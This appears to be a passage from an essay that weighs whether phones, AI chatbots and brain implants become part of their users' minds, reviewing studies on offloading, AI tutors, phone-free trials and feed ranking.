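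The result about saved and erased statements has held up better, but only when people had seen that saving worked. The Hechinger Report describes how Schooler and Storm, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, reproduced it in 2021 after adding a practice round in which people could see whether saving worked. People who had seen it work remembered erased statements better than saved ones, while those who had seen it fail showed no such difference. A second experiment found the effect again across ten topics of trivia. *Pushing the Boundaries of the Google Effect*, a thesis from the same university, also reports that the effect depended on a reliable system, and that people's familiarity with a topic made no difference.

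People seem to leave information to a device only when they trust it and have easy access to it. This fits the account of Clark and Chalmers, who set the same conditions for Otto's use of his notebook, but someone who considers the notebook a mere tool would predict the same behaviour, since people don't rely on tools that keep failing.

The same is true of offloading in general. Suppose a woman trusts her computer with a fact and can't recall it an hour later. On Clark's account, the fact is still among her beliefs, and the experimenter has tested her with part of her memory missing. On Rupert's, she has a good tool and sensibly didn't memorize what it stored. Both accounts predict the same score and disagree about whether the file counts as part of her memory, so memory experiments can't establish the cyborg claim, however large the effect. They could have weakened it, because if people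 had remembered saved facts just as well as erased ones, there would be little sign that the computer had taken over any remembering.

Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined the results of many studies and found that these effects were stronger on phones than on computers, and weaker in people who already knew more. The second finding is plausible, because someone who knows a lot about birds can connect a new fact about ostriches to what they already know. But they count several things as "Google effects", including how highly people rate their own minds, so their analysis doesn't provide a single figure for how much people forget because of their phones.

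### What saving makes room for

Forgetting a saved list may also be useful. In 2015, Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had people study a list of words, either save the file or close it without saving, and then study a second list. People who had saved the first list remembered more of the second, probably because words from the first list otherwise interfere with learning new ones. Scientific American reports that the lists had eight words, and that the benefit disappeared when the first file had only two, too few to interfere much. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, 48 students in a second experiment gained nothing from saving when they thought the saved file might not be there later.

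*Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) reports the same benefit in three new experiments, one of which extended it from words to movements. In the third experiment, people also remembered the saved words less well. So saving seems to help people learn other material but remember less of what they saved.

How much people lose by relying on stored information depends on what mental work they skip. In the experiments reported in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, people typed lists of words into a text file. Those who could rely on the file did less to relate the words to one another and to notice what was distinctive about each. This hardly matters for a shopping list, whose items have no interesting relations, but it would matter a great deal for lecture notes, because someone who leaves an argument to a file may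 never work out how its steps fit together.

Offloading may not explain every loss of this kind. When Linda Henkel took students round a museum, they remembered less about the objects they had photographed than about the ones they had only looked at. *Forget in a Flash* (2018), by Julia Soares and Benjamin Storm, found a similar loss even when people knew that they would not keep the photographs, and so had little reason to rely on the camera to remember for them. Perhaps using the camera took their attention away from the object, in which case some of what looks like offloading is only distraction.

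People also decide whether to offload based on beliefs that may be false. In *Using Tools to Help Us Think* (2019), Patrick Weis and Eva Wiese gave participants a task much like the Tetris example. Participants turned shapes on the screen less when they believed the screen was unreliable, whether or not it was. In *Optimal Use of Reminders* (2020), Sam Gilbert and colleagues let participants choose between setting reminders and earning more by relying on memory. Participants chose reminders too often, apparently in part because they underrated their own memories. People's reliance on their phones is therefore a poor guide to how much they need them.

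### An extra word in the file

Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook. Evan Risko and colleagues tried something very similar in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (2019). People stored lists of words in a file and later used the file to recall them. After a few rounds without tampering, the experimenters secretly added a word to the file. People rarely noticed, and they often accepted the extra word as one they had studied.

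The experiment supports Sterelny's warning about tampering, but it also supports Clark's reply that people often don't bother to check. When people trust a file this completely, it does much of what memory does, and it can mislead them as memory can.

But a forged line in a bank statement would fool many customers too, and few of them would call the bank part of their memory. The experiment also suggests that when people keep notes with a chatbot that can edit those notes, the entries they would accept without question need better protection than the ones they would check.

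### Mistaking the web's knowledge for one's own

Some experiments test how well people judge the limits of their own knowledge. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked some people to search the web for answers to questions such as how a zip works, and others to answer without it. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects, such as the weather or American history. The searchers rated themselves about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. They also chose pictures of more active-looking brains when asked which picture showed how their own brain would look at work.

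People who searched the web rated their own knowledge more highly even when they didn't find the answers, while people who only followed a link to an answer did not. So searching itself seems to have made people feel knowledgeable, perhaps because typing a question and getting a response resembles searching one's memory.

In Adrian Ward's *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021), participants answered general-knowledge questions with or without Google, then predicted their scores on another quiz with no outside help. Those who had used Google predicted higher scores. The Psychologist reports that the effect was clearest after moderately difficult questions. Easy questions had no effect, and hard ones raised only predictions of future performance. That makes sense, because people can usually tell that they know the capital of France and don't know the capital of Burkina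 Faso, so they are less likely to mistake Google's knowledge for their own.

Ward asked the searchers to predict how they would do without help. Looking up the answers to one set of questions doesn't teach anyone the answers to another, so their predictions had no good basis, even if the web counts as part of the mind and someone with a browser open really does know more. Fisher, Goddu and Keil's searchers made a similar mistake about subjects they hadn't looked up.

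These results show that people lose track of which knowledge is in their heads, but they don't show where the mind's boundary is, because a feeling of ownership can be wrong. When an experimenter strokes a rubber hand in time with a person's own hidden hand, the rubber hand can feel like the person's own. Some stroke patients insist that their own left arm belongs to somebody else.

The web doesn't always make people more confident. *Answers at Your Fingertips* (2015), by Amanda Ferguson, David McLean and Evan Risko, found that people were less willing to say they knew the answer to a question when they had internet access. This is compatible with Ward's finding, since people can feel cleverer in general and still be less sure of a particular answer. Ferguson's participants were judging one answer that they could easily check, whereas Ward's were judging their abilities after a successful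 quiz.

One of Ward's experiments bears on Musk's argument about bandwidth. When Ward delayed Google's results by 25 seconds, using Google no longer raised people's confidence in their own knowledge. The delay seems to remind people that the information came from somewhere else, although a delay need not put information outside the mind, as with Lucy's slow memory. If it does remind them, a faster connection might well make a computer *feel* more like part of its user, who would then be more likely to overrate what she could do without it.

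### A silent phone on the desk

In *Brain Drain* (2017), Adrian Ward, Kristen Duke, Ayelet Gneezy and Maarten Bos tested whether a phone affects people who are not using it. In two experiments with about 800 participants in all, people silenced their phones and left them face down on the desk, kept them in a pocket or bag, or left them in another room. They then took tests such as remembering letters while doing sums. On average, people whose phones were in another room did best, and people whose phones were on the desk did worst. Most participants said the phone had made no difference. Ward and his colleagues proposed that resisting the urge to check a phone uses up some attention, even when people aren't aware of the urge.

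The same year, *Smartphones and Cognition*, a review of the field, described the evidence for tangible effects of phones on attention and memory as limited. Later work has done little to strengthen the evidence that a silent phone has an effect. Ana Ruiz Pardo and John Paul Minda repeated the study in 2022 and did not find the effect. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also disagree. Tobias Böttger and colleagues (2023) found a small average negative effect, while Andree Hartanto and colleagues (2024) found no reliable one. Any effect is small enough that the result depends on which studies researchers include and how they combine them. A phone that buzzes with a message, by contrast, can clearly be distracting.

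Even if the effect were real, it would be strange evidence that a phone is part of its owner's mind. A phone that takes effort to ignore is the opposite of Clark's transparent tools, and taking part of someone's mind out of the room shouldn't help her remember letters. This objection isn't decisive, because losing a tune stuck in her head would also help her remember, and the tune is certainly in her mind. These experiments give little support to Altman's complaint about his attention span, because he was describing years of heavy use, while each participant's test lasted less than an hour and involved a phone the participant wasn't touching.

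### Finding the way without GPS

The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) cites research by Masashi Sugimoto and colleagues in which people who had followed a route with a navigation app were worse at retracing it unaided than people who had used a paper map. This is similar to the result with saved statements, because a driver who expects the app to tell her where to turn has less reason to notice landmarks.

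A bigger worry is that years of using GPS might weaken people's ability to navigate without it. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot, in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. The title says that GPS use causes the harm, but this comparison can't establish that. Dahmani and Bohbot did not decide who used GPS, so perhaps people who were already bad at finding their way used it more. They argue against this because the heavier users did not seem to have turned to GPS out of a poor sense of direction, but that evidence relies on people's own judgement of their navigation skills.

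To get better evidence, the researchers tested 13 of the drivers again three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. This follow-up measured change in the same people, but the sample was very small. With 13 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so any significant correlation will probably exaggerate the true one. One or two unusual drivers could also account for much of the result. Something other than GPS, such as driving less or moving to a smaller town, might have changed both how the drivers navigated and how well they did it.

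I think people probably get worse at finding their way if they never practise, but this would not show that a navigation app had become part of them. People who take the lift every day may get out of breath on the stairs, but that doesn't make the lift part of their bodies. A device can make its user less capable without merging with her, so evidence that people are losing a skill can't by itself support the cyborg claim.

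### Accepting wrong answers from AI

A person who saves a fact can look it up again unchanged, but an AI assistant may give her a wrong answer she has never seen before. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), a working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, reports three experiments with 1,372 people on what people do when this happens. The experiments used reasoning puzzles that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

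Shaw and Nave secretly instructed an AI assistant to give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others, then let participants consult it. In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even though it often misled them. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the damage but did not remove it. Shaw and Nave call this reliance on the assistant "cognitive surrender".

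The name is a little harsh, because anyone who had used a good chatbot would have expected it to solve puzzles like these, and the experimenters had sabotaged it. It is reasonable to trust a source that has nearly always been right, even if it fails during the experiment. But the result shows how much people's accuracy can depend on a system they don't check. Those who accepted its answers at once also met Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement, but that did not make the answers correct.

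In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues studied how well people judge the work they do with AI. Participants, 246 in all, used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. They scored about 3 points higher than earlier test-takers had without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. The gain is less certain than the overestimate because the earlier test-takers were not a randomly chosen control group.

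Ward's quiz-takers overrated what they could do without Google, whereas Fernandes's participants overrated what they had just done with ChatGPT. So Fernandes's participants weren't only taking credit for the machine's knowledge. Their self-ratings were too high even if person and chatbot count as a single mind.

The overestimate is also a reason to be careful with surveys. Yan, Fang and Zou (2026), in *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking*, asked 421 Chinese undergraduates about their AI use and their thinking, and those who used AI more reported stronger analytical skills. If using AI makes people overrate themselves, it could produce this result without improving anyone's thinking. They say their data can't establish causes. They also describe an experiment that measured what students did instead of asking them. Students who wrote with ChatGPT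 produced essays about as good as those of students helped by a human expert, but did much less to monitor and direct their own thinking.

The study that received the most attention was *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They divided 54 people into three equal groups, which wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with neither. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in this group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

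The recordings are not evidence that ChatGPT damages the brain, although popular accounts treated them that way. People who let a chatbot write their sentences compose less, so they would be expected to show less of the brain activity that goes with composing. The failure to quote has a similar explanation, since people remember sentences better when they have thought them up. The groups were small, and the work had not been peer reviewed when it made the news. In a fourth session, the ChatGPT users wrote without it and the people who had worked unaided used it, but only 18 people came back, which is too few to say much about lasting effects.

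The inability to quote is still relevant to the idea of midtended cognition, which requires the person to keep some sense of being the author. Someone who can't remember one sentence of an essay she finished a few minutes ago has a rather weak claim to be its author, even if she chose the topic and approved the text, as a minister does with a speechwriter's draft.

Klein and Klein (2025), in *The extended hollowed mind*, argue that chatbots are riskier than earlier tools because they can take over the work of weighing evidence and constructing an argument, which is how people come to understand a subject. They fear this will leave users with a "hollowed mind". The difference is real, and it fits the finding that people who offload a list do less to relate its items. But they also say it is well documented that offloading erodes thinking, and cite the 2011 study by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner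 as an important precursor. That study did not track participants long enough to see whether their memory got worse. Trials that take an AI tutor away after students have practised with it come closer to testing for erosion.

A planned trial may show how hard people think while they use a chatbot. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which 160 students write an essay, half with ChatGPT and half with a plain text editor. The researchers will measure the students' pupil width and brain blood flow, both of which change with mental effort. If the ChatGPT group makes less effort, one could say that part of the thinking has moved into the machine, or that the students have delegated the work, as they might to another person.

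## What happens when the phone or implant is taken away

If a phone is part of its owner's mind, taking it away should do some damage. Clark and Chalmers write that a coupled system becomes less competent when it loses its outside part, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". Musk's comparison of a forgotten phone to a missing limb is about how the loss feels, which is separate from any loss of competence. People can badly miss something that never helped them do anything, such as cigarettes, and may not miss a spellchecker even if they make more mistakes without it.

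Losing almost any useful tool makes people less competent, so a drop in competence can't show that a device is part of a mind. Forgetting facts saved on the device can't show it either. But if people could lose a device and be no worse off, there would be little reason to count it as part of their minds. A short separation proves little either way. In Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, Otto relies on a notebook as his memory, and they don't think he loses his beliefs when he showers without it.

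### What people say about their phones

In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 46% of American smartphone owners said they "couldn't live without" their phone, while 54% called it "not always needed". *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) cites survey evidence that half of American smartphone users, and four in five of those under 30, worry that they use their phones too much.

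Psychologists measure the fear of being without a phone with a questionnaire that Caglar Yildirim and Ana-Paula Correia published in 2015. People rate 20 statements, some about being unable to look things up and others about being out of touch with family and friends. A high score can have practical causes. A father whose child has a severe allergy will worry if the school can't ring him, and he would worry just as much about a broken landline.

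Consumer researchers ask more directly whether possessions belong to the self. On a scale that Eugene Sivadas and Karen Machleit published in 1994, people rate how far they agree that a possession is part of who they are. Many people would agree about a wedding ring, which stores no information and does no thinking. Otto might deny that his notebook is part of who he is because he finds it a humiliating reminder of his illness, but he would still need it to find the museum.

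People's answers about whether they could live without a phone are fair evidence of the feeling Musk describes, but they don't help much in deciding where a mind ends. The answers are also partly predictions, because most people who say they couldn't live without a phone have never tried.

### A ringing phone out of reach

In a 2015 study, Russell Clayton, Glenn Leshner and Anthony Almond had 40 iPhone users do two word-search puzzles. During one puzzle, the users were briefly separated from their phones, which rang where they could not answer them. Their heart rate and blood pressure rose, they felt more anxious, and they found fewer words. They also rated the phone as less of an extension of themselves.

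Clayton and his colleagues took this to mean that people feel diminished without their phones. The lower ratings could also mean that a phone seems less like part of its owner once it is taken away. That would make it very different from a limb, which amputees often still feel years after losing it.

The puzzle scores have little to do with merger. Losing part of your mind should make you worse at whatever that part did, and nobody needs a phone to find words in a grid. A ringing phone that you can't answer is distracting, and it may make you wonder whether something has happened at home. In the experiments with silent phones, by contrast, any difference favored having the phone in another room.

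### Losing an AI tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much better test of competence, run at a high school in Turkey with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered. The pupils then worked through practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. For the practice problems, some classes had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints but held back the answers, and the rest had only their textbooks and notes. The researchers assigned whole classes to these three groups, and chance decided which group each pupil was in.

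Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook pupils in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than the textbook pupils in practice and about the same as them in the exam.

The first group's advantage disappeared when the chatbot was taken away, as Clark and Chalmers would predict, and a calculator would have produced the same pattern. But these pupils also did worse than pupils who had never had a chatbot, probably because they had missed a chance to learn a skill rather than lost one they already had. People learn from practice problems by working them out, and Bastani and colleagues found that the most common message to the plain chatbot was just a request for the answer. The chatbot was right only about half the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain much of the harm. Most were errors of logic, and pupils did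 not do clearly worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems where it tended to make such errors.

Pupils who had used the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those who had used the hint-giving version overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

Clark and Chalmers could fit this into their account, because a brain that developed around a tool might well do worse alone than one that never had it. But a child whose mother does her homework for her would also do worse alone than one who never had that help, and few people would conclude that her mother had become part of her mind.

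*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap after only about ten minutes. People recruited online solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip a problem by clicking a button. The table gives the results for those three problems.

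| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI removed / never had AI | Skipped: AI removed / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not statistically significant) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but the assistant could solve those problems for the people who had it. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of 163 people from the group without AI but only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the next experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, which is the more believable figure.

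Nobody forgets how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. The more likely explanation is again that one group had practised and much of the other had not. In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as those who had never had the assistant. (People chose for themselves how to use it, so the answer-seekers may have differed in other ways, although they had done about as well as everyone else on the test beforehand.)

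Liu and colleagues attribute the skipping to a loss of persistence, but some of it may have been annoyance. Skipping carried no penalty, and these people had just lost something useful in the middle of a dull task. In the second experiment, the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but it contained only worked answers they had already seen, so they had little reason to be annoyed.

The harm can outlast a single session. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a later study involving Hamsa Bastani, in which students trained at a game. Those who could use AI help whenever they liked learned less, and they were still behind when tested weeks later. They understood the problem, and one said that using the help "won't win me games against humans later on", but they still used it when they faced a difficult position.

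### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

People who give up social media can lose knowledge too, though of a different sort. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited American Facebook users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for $102 or less, and paid a random group of them to do so before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. At the end, the people who left knew less about current news and were slightly happier. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 54th.

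People who deactivated Facebook missed news, much as if they had cancelled a newspaper, rather than forgetting news they already knew. If Facebook had held part of their minds, deactivating it should have taken away things they already relied on it to know, such as their friends' birthdays, and a news quiz doesn't test for that.

The trial also shows why forecasts in surveys need some caution. People seem to have missed Facebook less than they had expected. The typical user had wanted about $100 to give it up for four weeks. Afterward, people asked for somewhat less to stay off longer, and they used it about a fifth less once they could return.

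Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger study before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 users of Facebook or Instagram. They paid a random group to stay off for six weeks and compared them with people who stayed off for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. Most people would not notice a change that small. This time the main measure of knowledge did not fall significantly, although the Facebook leavers seemed to know less general news. Both studies necessarily left out anyone who would not stay off for the money offered, and those people may have felt the loss most.

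In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to find out how much of their phone use people would actually choose. They put a tracking app on the phones of about 2,000 Android users. Participants who could set their own daily limits spent about 22 minutes less a day on the six most tempting kinds of app, such as Facebook and YouTube. The researchers paid other participants to cut down for three weeks. This group kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use had partly been habit.

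The researchers then fitted these results to an economic model of people who plan to use their phones less tomorrow than they will. In the model, poor self-control causes 31% of social media use. A different model would give a different percentage, but the finding that people welcome limits doesn't depend on the model. Altman's complaint that he has trouble resisting the algorithms fits this evidence quite well, but Musk's comparison of a phone to a limb fits it badly, because people don't set daily limits on using their limbs.

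### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo and colleagues asked 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada to install software that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text, and use the internet on other devices. A random half started at once, and the other half started two weeks later. Average screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161.

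With the block in place, the first group's well-being rose by 0.40 points on a seven-point index, while the waiting group's rose by 0.09. The first group also reported fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. Their attention improved on a five-minute task in which they pressed a key for pictures of cities but not for pictures of mountains. Castelo and colleagues compare the improvement in attention to being ten years younger.

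Their other comparisons overstate the block's effect. They say that giving up Facebook has only a fifth of the effect on well-being. But they measured their own effect against the spread in how much people's scores changed, which is smaller than the spread in the scores themselves. Measured against the spread in scores, as in the Facebook trials, the effect is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, or about three times the Facebook effect. They also describe the improvement in depression as larger than that from antidepressants, while warning that the samples and treatments are very different. Drug trials subtract the improvement seen with a placebo, but this trial had no placebo block. The participants knew what the study was about, and 83% of them were keen to use their phones less, so they had good reason to expect to feel better. The trial also found that 91% improved on at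 least one of three outcomes, but 87.5% would do so if each outcome were decided by a coin toss.

The result on the attention task is harder to explain by expectation, because people can try harder but can't simply report a better score. It is therefore good evidence that constant internet access does some harm to people who already think they overuse it. It is weaker evidence about people who are content with their phones.

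Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block in place for at least 10 of the 14 days, and about 200 never set it up. Musk might take this as a sign that people can't manage without their digital layer. Some participants surely needed it, to find an address or pay for parking, but others may just have craved it. *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone*, a trial in which people used their phones an hour less each day for two weeks, notes that cutting down typically brings an early phase of craving, which extra exercise seemed to ease.

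Craving fades with time but the need for a limb does not, so changes in mood can help distinguish the two. Castelo and colleagues texted people four times a week to ask them to rate their mood from 1 to 10. The first group averaged 6.62 during its block, compared with 6.02 in the waiting group, and its ratings rose over the fortnight. People who had lost something essential would be unlikely to feel steadily better from the first week.

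Giving up the phone entirely may not be the best way to get these benefits. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which one group gave up their phones, another used them an hour less a day, and a third carried on as usual. The first two groups both became more satisfied with life, but four months later the people who had only cut down were doing better than those who had abstained. This makes sense if a phone is partly useful and partly a nuisance.

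### When losing a part helps

These improvements are hard to reconcile with the view that the phone is part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers's comparison with the brain suggests that losing the phone should make a person worse off, but in these trials people felt and concentrated better. The natural conclusion is that the phone had been interfering with their minds from outside.

The best reply is that biological parts can do harm too. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. The seizures became much rarer, although the tissue had certainly been part of his brain. Unwelcome parts of a mind are just as common. A man who stopped brooding over an old insult would probably concentrate better, even though the grudge had been part of his mind.

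I think this reply succeeds, but it leaves the removal test very weak. If a person does worse without her phone, it counts as part of her, and if she does better, it counts as a bad part, so no result could count against the claim. For the test to be useful, we have to specify what the part does and check whether that still gets done without it. Molaison's operation is a grim example of the test working. It ended most of his seizures but also his ability to form new lasting memories, which showed that the removed tissue had been needed to form them.

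A phone's contacts list would pass this stricter test, because most people who lost it could not ring their own sister from memory. A feed does worse. Castelo and colleagues found that people with blocked phones spent more time seeing friends, exercising and being outdoors, and consumed less media across all their devices. They didn't look elsewhere for much of what the feed had provided.

The block also left in place the things with the best claim to be part of a mind. People could still make calls, so they kept their contacts and anything else stored on the phone. They lost the web, the live map and the feed, most of which fail the four conditions anyway. So the trial doesn't contradict Clark and Chalmers, but it does count against Musk's "digital tertiary layer", which includes everything on the phone. Even that evidence is incomplete, because the trial did not measure what people could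 no longer do. Some may have felt calmer but also got lost more often.

### The implant that "became me"

Rita Leggett, an Australian who had lived with severe epilepsy for most of her life, joined the first human trial of a device made by NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, software estimated how likely a seizure was, and coloured lights on a handheld unit showed her the result. When the warning light came on, she could take medication or get somewhere safe.

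A woman with a NeuroVista brain implant said the device "became me". According to the magazine article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she lived happily with it for three years. In 2013 her neurologist told her that NeuroVista had run out of money and that the implant would have to come out. She tried to buy it but could not.

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, draw on interviews with one patient over six years. With the implant, she felt more capable of acting and more continuous as a person. She suffered lasting trauma after its removal. They believe this is the first reported case of its kind and argue that the removal may have violated her rights, because it took away abilities she had gained only through the device.

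Leggett's device worked in a surprisingly ordinary way, though her words sound like the strongest evidence for merger so far. It read her brain directly but sent nothing back to it. She looked at a light, as Otto looks at a page, and the light carried very little information. She also learned something from it that she didn't yet know, so it fails the condition of past endorsement, as a web search does. A person can evidently feel merged with a device that is slow and stores none of her beliefs. This counts against the idea that merger needs a fast connection, and also against the idea that feeling merged is a good guide to what belongs to a mind.

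Her distress can be explained without assuming that she had merged with the implant. Other people had decided to remove it, and her seizures again came without warning, which would frighten anyone. Someone who lost a dog trained to warn of seizures might grieve as deeply.

For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert and other colleagues interviewed six people with implants of this kind. Some felt more in control and more themselves, but the device caused others severe distress and a feeling that they had lost control. Whether an implant feels like part of the person or like an intruder apparently depends on more than the hardware.

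### Arbaugh's failing threads

Noland Arbaugh temporarily lost some of the function of his Neuralink implant. In the weeks after his operation in January 2024, most of the implant's threads pulled back from his brain tissue, which made the cursor much harder to control. Neuralink could not simply put the threads back, so its engineers changed how the software interpreted the remaining signals. His control recovered and then surpassed its earlier level. Arbaugh later said he had cried when he thought it was over.

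Before the implant, he had used a computer by tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth. He told Vance, "I just draw in resources and give nothing out." The implant let him play video games again and gave him a part in research that might help other people. Losing it would have meant going back to the stick, and perhaps to feeling useless.

Arbaugh's loss is the closest to Musk's missing limb, since the implant did the work of his hand. It is also a clear case of the drop in competence that Clark and Chalmers describe. But a broken powered wheelchair would cause a similar drop and perhaps similar tears. Vance also reports that Arbaugh loved the idea of becoming a cyborg before the surgery, so he isn't a neutral witness on whether he had merged with anything.

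A single case can establish a good deal when somebody measures the right thing, as psychologists did by testing Molaison. He learned to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved from day to day without remembering that he had tried it before. His results showed that skills and memories of events depend on different parts of the brain.

The evidence from Leggett's case is mostly her own testimony. It shows that a device can feel like part of a person, and that removing one doesn't always just return the patient to her earlier condition. It can't show how common such feelings are, or how much of her suffering came from losing the device rather than from her epilepsy. Arbaugh's case adds a measurable loss of control, but it can't show whether his mind extended to the implant.

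The contrast with phone users is also less informative than it looks, because the people in the phone trials were mostly healthy, had agreed to the separation, and knew it would end. Leggett lost her implant permanently and against her will. A fairer comparison would be with people who need their phones as Otto needs his notebook, such as a woman with memory loss who keeps her day in her notes, or a blind man who uses the camera to read labels.

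## Theories of how a feed can steer its user

The people who felt better after two weeks without mobile internet could have switched it off at any time before the trial. Theories of ranking offer explanations for why people keep using feeds that do them little good, and how a feed might change what they want from it.

### Scoring a post

The score that decides a post's place in a typical feed is a weighted sum. The system multiplies the predicted chance of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results:

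score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a reply × weight of a reply) + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. Post A, a photo of a friend's new kitchen, has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Post B, a rant about cyclists, has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54. The feed shows the rant first, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it.

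These weights are invented, but the order depends heavily on them. If a reply counted no more than a like, the kitchen post would rank first, by 0.11 to 0.09. The rant ranks first once a reply is worth more than 1.5 likes. An engineer who changes that one number changes what people see first, even if the engineer has no opinion about cyclists. A reply that thanks the writer also adds as much to the score as one that calls him an idiot.

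Platforms that rank content by signals such as "likes, comments and playtime" assume that what people do shows what they want, according to *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022). The paper argues that this assumption is often false.

### One more potato chip

Their example is a party guest who finds he has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. His host might conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, he would probably have welcomed the refill.

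Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. When a post appeals to her impulsive side, she goes straight to the next one without considering whether to leave. They call the chance of this happening the post's "moreishness". Otherwise, she considers whether to stay. Her reflective side also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that she may scroll impulsively once she does. They treat her reflective preferences as what she really wants.

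Each visit has two phases. At first she wants to be there, because the posts are worth more to her on average than whatever else she could be doing. At some point she has had enough, but she goes on scrolling for as long as the posts keep drawing her on. Let *v* be the average value of a post, *W* the value of the time it takes, *q* the chance after each post that she still wants more, and *p* the moreishness. On average, the visit is worth

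(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

to her. The first term is her gain from the posts she wanted, and the second is her loss from the posts she didn't. The average number of posts she sees is 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*), so moreishness makes the visit longer and less valuable. The table works this out for *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, which means that she wants ten posts on average.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts seen per visit | Value of the visit to her |
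|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | None, because she stays away | 0 |

A company that measured only the length of visits would see steady improvement and then lose her completely. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting an addictive product "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. If only moreishness changes, her visits are longest, at 20 posts in this example, just when she gains nothing from them.

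But she could also see 20 posts and gain 20, if the posts had no moreishness and held her interest twice as long. The company could not tell these two visits apart by their length. In this model, even a platform whose only aim was to make its users happy would therefore make the same mistake, and so would a charity that offered a browser plug-in to re-rank people's feeds by their past activity.

Moreish posts are often better posts, so making every post duller wouldn't solve the problem. In another version of the model, value rises with moreishness, and the user at first gains as both increase. Past a certain point, she loses more from staying too long than she gains from the better posts. The effect of a design feature such as autoplay also depends on the content, just as an automatic refill does more harm with chips than with salad.

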